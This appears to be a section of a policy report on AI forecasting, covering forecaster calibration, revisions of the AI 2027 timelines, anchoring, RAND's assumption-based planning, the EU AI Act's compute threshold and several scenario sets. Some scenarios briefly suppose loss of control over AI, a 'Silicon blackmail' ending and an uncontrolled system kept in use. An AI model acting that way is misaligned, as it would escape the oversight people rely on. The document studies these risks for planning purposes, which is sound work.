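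By a standard formula, if the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them is as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 421 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, chosen here for illustration, that is about three. Combining forecasts still helps. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had some advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Asking an AI model does not avoid the problem either, at least for science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that all six models it tested dated scientific advances too late on average.

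The results also depend on who made the forecasts. AI Digest recruited people who follow AI closely and mostly expected it to advance quickly, which it did in 2025. The same group might have done badly in a slow year. AI Digest's 2026 survey will provide another year of data. It closed on 25 January and covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, with questions that run to the end of December.

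Organisers also choose questions that they will be able to score, which favours benchmarks over work that needs judgement. Benchmarks also have a history of scores to extrapolate from. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's effects outside the laboratory, so that forecasters have a similar record to extrapolate from there. Until then, a good record on benchmarks is little evidence that a person's forecasts of employment or loss of control will be accurate. In one direct check, the institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-range questions with their estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, and found almost no correlation.

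## How forecasts of automated AI research have been revised

Research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development in place of people. Unlike benchmark forecasts, which can be checked within a year or so, forecasts of research automation can't be checked yet, and the main evidence about their quality is how they have changed. The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions in unusual detail. After April 2025 it moved its forecast dates later by years, and in 2026 it moved them earlier again.

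### What *AI 2027* predicted

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues describe a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains AI systems to speed up its own research. AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They published two endings, one where the AI race continues and one where it slows. They wanted the scenario to be accurate, so they included many figures that can be checked against events, such as the leading company having annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by 2026.

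The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Two versions of the group's model had given medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland set his own median for that milestone at 2030, because the model might be flawed or leave something out, and then added a year for AI to progress from coding to the other cognitive tasks. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a newer median, or with the output of a newer model, and so overstated how far the authors had pushed back their forecasts.

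### Grading the predictions for 2025

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's first months with events. For each of 15 numerical predictions it calculated a pace, which is 1 if events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took about six months to get there, which is a pace of roughly a third.

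The group's overall figure, about 65%, depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which had mostly grown on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The group preferred to average within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. It reasoned that most of the uncertainty lies in what AI can do with a given amount of compute, so compute should not dominate the result. That choice is defensible, but someone with other priorities could have reported the median.

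The grade for time horizons depended on which forecast was used, because the curve that the group originally published contained an error. The longest 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the 2025 model. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. AI's boost to software research lagged behind the scenario, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the boost in early 2025. Most of the scenario's descriptions held up, including agents that impress in demonstrations and often fail in practice. An exception was OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its rivals, as the group judged the top American companies to be within two months of one another.

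The group then lengthened the scenario's timeline to match. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 became 32 months, ending in late 2027. The arrival of superintelligence moved from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff shifted the whole window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This calculation assumes that one ratio holds throughout. The predictions for 2025 mostly tested ordinary trends, while the dramatic events predicted for 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research. Slow progress in 2025 was therefore weak evidence about that feedback, which surprised the group later in the year.

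### The updates of April and August 2026

In April the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for an "automated coder" earlier. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

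Part of the change came from new data. METR had revised its tasks and newly tested models had stayed on the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Another part came from Kokotajlo's judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, without any change in the measured trend.

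In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates slightly earlier and said that better methods had made them somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

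### The jump in November

Less than three months later, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues said they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone substantially slowed development on purpose. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the historical rate, by METR's more exact figure. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the increase, or about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the group set its model to roughly follow the course of *AI 2027*, and in that run the pace reached 1.7 in about April 2027. Actual progress in early November 2026 was therefore about five months ahead of the scenario.

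In August, the chance of such a large speed-up had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several simpler methods alongside the unchanged model. From that model, they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimates.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
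| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each extra point on a capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming software progress can sustain its own acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
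| Extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The February date is early because, in the runs behind it, AI usually reaches the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and because the runs include further gains from automation. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model gave a later date. The dates in the table span about sixteen months, but most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than six separate confirmations would be.

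Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error in both the model's parameters and its structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, though one of their leading candidates concerns AI coding just short of full automation. An earlier revision also suggests this cause. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the December 2025 version, put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had, largely because it assumed less speed-up before that point. The November evidence suggests that this reduction was too large. Davidson, who also moved his dates much earlier, gives two possible causes: AI may be speeding up coding more than he expected, or it may be better at research itself.

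### How solid is the 1.7?

The model may also be less wrong than it looks, because nobody measured the 1.7 directly. 凤凰网 reports that the group acknowledged that a published curve supports the 1.9, while outsiders have far less evidence for AI's 80% share. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total pace puts AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6. At the low end, little of the model's apparent error would remain.

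Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but later grew uncomfortable with them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR played down faster growth in training compute as a cause but did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would by itself raise the overall pace 1.24-fold. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute, so Tadepalli expects higher productivity and faster growth in experimental compute to matter about equally.

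Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of their own productivity. If AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This figure understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and it comes from a different company, but those differences would have to be very large to explain the gap between 1.3 and seven.

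A further objection applies only to the forecast of 35% to 65% for all white-collar work. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research. Its findings don't show whether a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master fields where data is hard to collect, and people who expect slow progress have long doubted that it could. The white-collar forecast therefore has weaker support than the prediction of a superhuman researcher in 2027.

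### Poor calibration or proper updating?

Other commentators agreed with the direction of the November update but objected to its timing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He wrote that many people should have made much of their update months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. His complaint relies on the rule of probability that if forecasters can tell which way their next revision will probably go, they should already have moved their forecast in that direction.

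Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and expects next month's evidence to change this to either 60% or 20%. If both are equally likely, the average is 40% and the forecast is consistent. But if the forecaster thinks the rise to 60% has three chances in four, the average is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, and 50% is what the forecaster should say today. In symbols, for any later time t,

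p(now) = E[ p(t) ]

where E is the average over everything the forecaster might learn by then. Large revisions are compatible with this rule, as long as nobody could have guessed their direction.

The rule holds for the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not for a median date, which moves later whenever time passes without the event. If the chance of the event is the same every year, the median stays the same number of years away, so it moves a year later each year.

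The AI Futures Project has listed its two main forecasters' median estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The last row below applies the shift the project announced in April.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
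| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Counting the small move in August 2026 and the large one in November, Kokotajlo revised his forecast eleven times. He moved it earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times, so the direction reversed only twice in ten chances. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer reversals would happen about 5% of the time. Lifland's medians also moved in the same direction for long runs. This suggests that both men updated too slowly, and that someone who had seen one revision could have made a fair guess at the direction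 of the next.

It is only a weak sign, because Lifland reconstructed Kokotajlo's two earliest medians from partial probabilities. The two men also share models and evidence, so their forecasts aren't independent. The passage of time explains some of the shift to later dates, but probably not most of it. Kokotajlo's median moved back by about two and a half years between February 2025 and January 2026, whereas a constant yearly chance would have moved it back by less than one year.

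The size of the swings is another check on the forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Going from 50% up to 70%, down to 40% and back to 70% gives 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.22, just under 0.25. Applying this check to the group requires its probability for one fixed date at every update, which can't be read from a list of medians.

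Tadepalli instead criticizes people's updates as "suspiciously asymmetric". This applies only partly to the group, which moved its dates later throughout 2025 as progress fell short of its expectations. Others did the same. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting eight-hour time horizons by then, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Kokotajlo revised his forecast that month after a conversation with him. The group has mostly revised its dates in the direction the evidence supported. Its larger fault was probably too much confidence in the model. It reported feeling more confident in August, then found in November that events had fallen in the last 4% of the model's distribution. That is only one surprise, though, and a well-calibrated forecaster should expect one that large in about 1 of every 25 forecasts.

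### Older forecasts

In records that go further back, most of the large revisions brought the dates closer. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, or by about 2061. A similar survey in 2022 gave almost the same date. ChatGPT came out between that survey and the next one in 2023, which gave 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 date. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected AI to be able to write a high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots could do that about three years early.

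Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when somebody could afford to train a human-level AI. It based its estimates of the compute required on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the report's inputs with later data. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her large error was assuming that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra warned in the report that she had done very little research on that input. In 2020, her median estimate for the arrival of AI that transforms the economy was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

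Amateur and semi-professional forecasters also moved their dates earlier. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI went from several decades away in 2020 to the early 2030s by the end of 2024. Lifland, for example, was slow to adjust because in 2021 he discounted short timelines, thinking that the field of AI safety attracted people who already believed in them. In July 2022, after models did far better on two benchmarks than he and other forecasters had predicted, he moved his median earlier by ten years.

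After that, forecasts moved in both directions. In January, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) described how short timelines became widespread in the field in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and how by the end of that year timelines were longer than before those models appeared. By November, Mowshowitz listed people who had returned to shorter timelines, among them Dwarkesh Patel, who now expected superintelligence by 2030. Between 2016 and 2024, a forecaster could have improved on the consensus by assuming that the next revision would bring the date closer, but that rule would have failed in late 2025.

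### Why these forecasts are hard to score

The milestones are vague, and small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers predicted that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 but that full automation of every occupation would not come until 2116, though the first would seem to make the second possible. Similarly, Kokotajlo's list of medians includes a November 2020 entry about a "point of no return" and a later one about automating 99% of remote jobs, yet presents both as forecasts of AGI. The group's newer definitions are more precise, but they depend on which of two things a company would rather give up. No company is likely to test this, and its managers might disagree about the answer.

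People also disagree about what would count as early evidence that AI progress will accelerate. In a pilot study by METR (2025), AI experts thought a threefold acceleration would become more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were not persuaded.

So few long-range forecasts have come due that supporters often point to a forecaster's earlier work. Kokotajlo's reputation owes much to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he published in 2021. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, praises the scenario as almost entirely right in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He also notes that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than predicted and that the expected wave of AI propaganda never came. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions held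 up, such as chatbots that turn into agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that most of those about politics and culture did not. If governments and public opinion now affect the pace of AI more than they did, a good technical record is a weaker guide to when AI research will be automated.

The relevant facts are also held inside companies. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's public report, arguing that it could help other developers speed up their research. Its rivals have the same reason for secrecy. A company could therefore automate its research months before anyone outside could confirm it, and forecasters who gave different dates might keep arguing about who was right. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Lifland and colleagues published theirs with a call for an industry-wide pause. If companies or governments agree to a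 pause, the forecasts for 2027 can't be fairly tested.

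## Finding a plan's assumptions and testing them against scenarios

Kokotajlo has revised his forecast eleven times since 2018. A ministry that had budgeted around any of those dates would probably have kept that date after he revised it, because people and organisations find it hard to move away from a number they started with. Planners can at least work out which numbers their plan depends on and what would happen if those numbers were wrong.

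### Why plans keep their first number

In a well-known experiment on anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel in front of each participant. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw a 10 and 45% among people who saw a 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) also describes a version with no outside number, in which students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in the opposite order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

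Later researchers have mostly confirmed the anchoring effect. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants and found larger effects than the original study had. However, the anchors were true statements, for example that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, so people may have reasonably treated them as hints. The evidence on prices is weaker. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated an experiment in which an arbitrary number had changed how much money people wanted for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect.

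Experts also seem to be prone to anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale let estate agents inspect a house and gave them different asking prices for it. Agents who saw a higher price valued the house more highly, though few named the price as a main influence. The date in a plan is more like an asking price than a random number, because it carries some information. Staying near it is therefore partly sensible, but planners err when they adjust it too little as the evidence changes.

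Organisations have good reasons to keep a number in a plan fixed. A finance ministry approves a single sum rather than a probability distribution, and changing the sum reopens negotiations with every other department. Suppliers charge extra when a customer changes the date or quantity in a contract. Legislators write fixed numbers into law because companies need to know in advance whether a rule applies to them. But over time people forget that the number was a guess. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book from the research institute RAND, describes how the assumptions behind a successful plan become hidden in an organisation's routines, until nobody can challenge them because everybody accepts them.

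### Assumption-based planning

RAND developed its method for the US Army, which wanted plans for up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been planning by extending current trends to a single most likely future. An earlier RAND report, *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), called that approach reasonable for the stable years of the Cold War but risky after them. RAND's method starts from an existing plan and has five steps. The labour ministry that wants to open retraining centres before 2030 can serve as an example.

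1. **List the assumptions.** The ministry has written down its date. It has probably not written down that displaced workers will want to retrain, or that the jobs they train for will still exist when they finish. Dewar recommends showing the list to outsiders, who often notice what seemed too obvious to the planners to mention.
2. **Find the load-bearing and vulnerable ones.** An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period could break it. The centres depend on a supply of electricity, but that is unlikely to fail. The continued existence of the target jobs is both load-bearing and vulnerable.
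3. **Set signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold which shows that an assumption is weakening, such as a fall in the share of early graduates who find work. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, which counts against using companies' announcements about their own models.
4. **Add shaping actions,** which make the assumption more likely to hold. The ministry could pay employers to reserve posts for graduates.
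5. **Add hedging actions,** which prepare for its failure. The ministry could sign a lease that it can end early and draft a scheme of income support.

Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. In Dewar's example, a dinner date depends on an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. Hedging actions are harder to think of than shaping actions, so Dewar and colleagues advise planners to imagine a world in which the assumption has already failed and to plan again from there.

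The method works best on a mature plan with a real budget, because limited resources force the trade-offs that expose a plan's assumptions. Even when it finds a problem, planners may not fix it in time. In late 2000, RAND analysts told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

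### A capability assumption in European law

The European Union's AI Act states an assumption of this kind as a number. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The National Law Review reports that amendments delayed many of the Act's other duties but not those for the largest models.

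Training compute was a sensible basis for the threshold. Models' performance improved predictably with it, and regulators can detect large training runs because only a few companies make the chips, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. Regulators can also act on it before anyone uses the model. The threshold dates from 2023, when GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was among the few models above it.

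Dewar's second step identifies four load-bearing assumptions: that few models exceed the threshold, that a model below it cannot match the dangerous abilities of those above it, that a model's abilities are fixed once training ends, and that regulators can find out how much compute a developer used.

Larger training runs have undermined the assumption about the number of models. The largest run of 2024, for xAI's Grok 3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

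Better algorithms have weakened the assumption about models below the threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, roughly the rate that Cotra's 2020 report missed, three years of progress reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 27. A developer could then match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2023 with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2026. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or letting the model compute for longer when it answers.

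Reasoning models do better when they compute for longer in use, so the assumption that abilities are settled after training no longer holds. *Beyond Training* finds that the Act sets no obligation based on the compute a model uses after training. The assumption about what regulators can find out is largely untested. Companies do not always disclose or even track the exact compute they use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical way to check their reports.

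The Act has some hedges. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it, and it can change the threshold without a new vote of the full Parliament. But the law has no formula for updating the threshold automatically, and as of April the Commission had not committed to creating one, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

One proposal is to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. This would cover fewer models but exempt more of those that have become dangerous through better algorithms. The threshold should rise with the largest training runs if the rule is meant to cover whichever models are most advanced, but fall as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model capable of a certain harm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes the best case for keeping some threshold, arguing that compute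 is objective and allows early action, and that regulators can use capability tests to recalibrate the number. More compute still tends to produce a more capable model, but the fixed number has become outdated.

### How planners build scenarios

Dewar builds scenarios in which a particular plan's assumptions fail. Most published AI scenarios instead start from uncertainties about the world, so that many organisations can use them. Convergence Analysis, a research group, calls these uncertainties strategic parameters in a review of scenario methods.

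The simplest approach varies one parameter. The economist Anton Korinek used three values for when artificial general intelligence arrives: about five years, about 20 years, and business as usual. A common alternative combines two extremes of two parameters in a grid of four scenarios. The OECD (2024) did this with safety and responsibility on one axis and inclusion and access on the other. Its scenarios are an ideal world, a worst case, and two worlds in which governments pursue one goal at the expense of the other. This grid is good for discussing priorities but less useful for testing a plan, because its axes describe how well governance turns out and not what might cause that.

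Combining parameters can change which strategy looks best. For example, Convergence Analysis suggests combining Korinek's three dates with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. A planner who generally prefers a late arrival might prefer an early one if safety turns out to be easy. Testing a strategy against one parameter at a time would not reveal this.

However, the number of combinations grows fast as parameters are added. To study EU competition law, Hua and Belfield used four parameters with three values each and one with six, which gives 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations. They mostly considered each parameter separately instead. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They reduced these to four scenarios by morphological analysis, a method that compares the values of different parameters, discards inconsistent combinations and groups the rest. They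 based the links between parameters on a survey of experts, so Convergence Analysis warns that the scenarios are only as predictive as the experts' forecasts.

Other writers skip the grid and tell one story in detail, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did in *AI 2027*. A single narrative covers far fewer possibilities, but its author has to explain how each event leads to the next.

### Five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations

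Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) combined these approaches in *Advanced AI*, a study from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. They began with 25 parameters that could change a major policy or investment decision, then removed those that were mainly causes or effects of others. They dropped public backlash because it matters mostly through its influence on treaties and investment, and job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes.

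Nine yes-or-no questions remained, each defined fairly exactly. For example, "automated AI R&D" means that AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into draft scenarios, and revised them with advice from 20 experts, excluding people directly affiliated with the AI industry. It did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The published version has five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control it.

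| Scenario | Premise | Initial yearly growth of the largest training run | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs short, and agents stay unreliable on long tasks | 2.5-fold | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable agents that still need oversight | 3-fold | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident interrupts fast progress | 3.25-fold | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause |
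| Arms Race | The United States and China back rival projects | 3.25-fold | Hot war; Multipolar world |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research and overtakes human experts | 3.5-fold | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control |

The EU's compute threshold works much better in some of these scenarios than in others. It works best in Big AI, where a model's capabilities depend largely on access to compute and only a handful of companies can afford enough of it.

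In the second ending of Plateau, a company releases a powerful model that anyone can download. Outsiders remove its safeguards in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. A compute threshold could have put duties on the original developer, but governments can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. They ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP only after the hacking has done damage.

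In Take-off, the leading company publishes a model that is five months behind the one it uses internally. In this scenario, the most important risks arise before release, and *Beyond Training* notes that the Act has exemptions for models that companies use only internally. Comparing the three stories suggests strengthening the rules on internal use and preparing for models that nobody can withdraw, changes that the number alone would not suggest.

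Some of the scenarios now fit the evidence better than others. In Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but the length of tasks that real agents could finish was still doubling every few months. Özcan and colleagues also used RE-Bench scores to describe each scenario. In Take-off, the score was about 1.21 at the end of 2025, while in Plateau the best agents reached at most about 1. The actual score was 1.13. A plateau could still begin later, but anyone using that scenario now needs to rewrite its opening.

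### The British and OECD sets

The British government has already rewritten its AI scenarios in this way. In 2023, its Government Office for Science (GO-Science) drew up a first set from five uncertainties with two extremes each. Of the 32 possible combinations, 13 passed a consistency check, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set and separates job losses from adoption, because widespread use of AI need not mean widespread unemployment.

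Capability progress slows in two of the new scenarios, continues in two and accelerates in one. The slowest scenario used to be "AI Disappoints". Its replacement, "Slow Burn", has AI writing nearly all code by 2030, so even the slowest scenario now assumes much more capable AI than it did three years ago. GO-Science leaves out any new action by the British government so that a department can add its own policy and see what changes. Özcan and colleagues wrote governments' responses into their stories, which makes the stories livelier but the effect of any one policy harder to isolate.

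The OECD scenario set from the first part of this report comes from the working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The scenario sets differ most at their extremes.

| Set | Slowest case | Fastest case |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues, July 2025 | Progress largely stalls by late 2026 | AI outperforms experts in most fields in 2028 and runs whole organisations by 2030 |
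| Hobbs and colleagues, February 2026 | Progress stalls, and AI does tasks of several hours with a lot of human help | AI matches human remote workers by 2030 |
| GO-Science, June 2026 | Progress slows after 2028, and AI still needs intermittent help | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 |

The fastest OECD scenario is close to the middle of the British range, where AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030. A policy could therefore pass every OECD test without being tested against AI that is better than human experts. Even the British scenarios are all slower than the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A department that doubts this forecast may still want to know how its plan would work if the forecast were right.

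Convergence Analysis argues that scenarios and forecasts work best together. Few strategies succeed in every scenario, so planners eventually need to know how likely the bad scenarios are. Forecasters can use scenarios to identify questions whose answers would change a decision.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, uses scenarios to test individual policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether some company or government could gain by acting differently.

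Retraining is one of its examples. Earlier waves of automation created new jobs, so governments tend to assume that displaced workers can move into them. The group asks where people would go if AI could do all knowledge work. Some might take manual jobs, or jobs in which customers want a human. The writer then has to say how many such jobs there are and how soon automated researchers would produce robots to do the manual ones. If robots come quickly, the ministry's centres would train people for jobs that are about to disappear. The plan's load-bearing assumption is that AI leaves enough work for people to move into. Retraining can still be a good policy where that holds, as in Slow Burn, where displaced workers find other careers, often at lower pay, and good courses could help them.

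The method also exposes plans whose parts do not fit together. While drafting a new scenario, the group had the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. It added an emergency programme earlier in the story to build that technology, and changed its own policy priorities as a result.

A more disputed example is legal liability for AI developers. In *AI 2027*, the leading company must decide whether to keep using a system it may not control while a rival is two months behind. The group doubts that the threat of lawsuits would decide this. Supporters of liability can answer that it is meant for other dangers, such as criminal misuse. The group accepts this, and the two sides can then debate which danger is more likely. That is more useful than debating whether liability sounds reasonable.

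One reader objected to the test of self-interest because some leaders act on pride or impulse. The group accepts that governments and companies may fail to pursue their own interests, but wants the writer to explain why. It also treats a plausible success story as a minimum requirement, so a plan that has one may still not be worth choosing.

### Does a detailed story seem too likely?

Added detail can make a story seem more likely, even to experienced forecasters. For *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension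 and 0.47% for both events, although the chance of both events cannot exceed the chance of one.

The AI Futures Project says anchoring on a single scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of writing it. To counter this, it favours writing many scenarios and choosing policies that work in most of them.

Writing many scenarios can also make people overestimate how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts imagine several ways different futures might come about. They found each future more likely as they worked through it, until their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Flexible thinkers, who had otherwise been the better forecasters, were the most affected. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 100% removes the contradiction, though not necessarily the bias. GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations avoid the issue by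 giving no probabilities, but readers will then form their own impressions of how likely each scenario is, and may overrate the most vivid one.

### When every scenario shares a mistake

A varied set of scenarios can still rest on one false assumption. In all five of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, the largest training run at first grows at least 2.5-fold a year. None begins with a sudden shortage of chips or money, so a plan could work in all five and still fail in a scenario that did.

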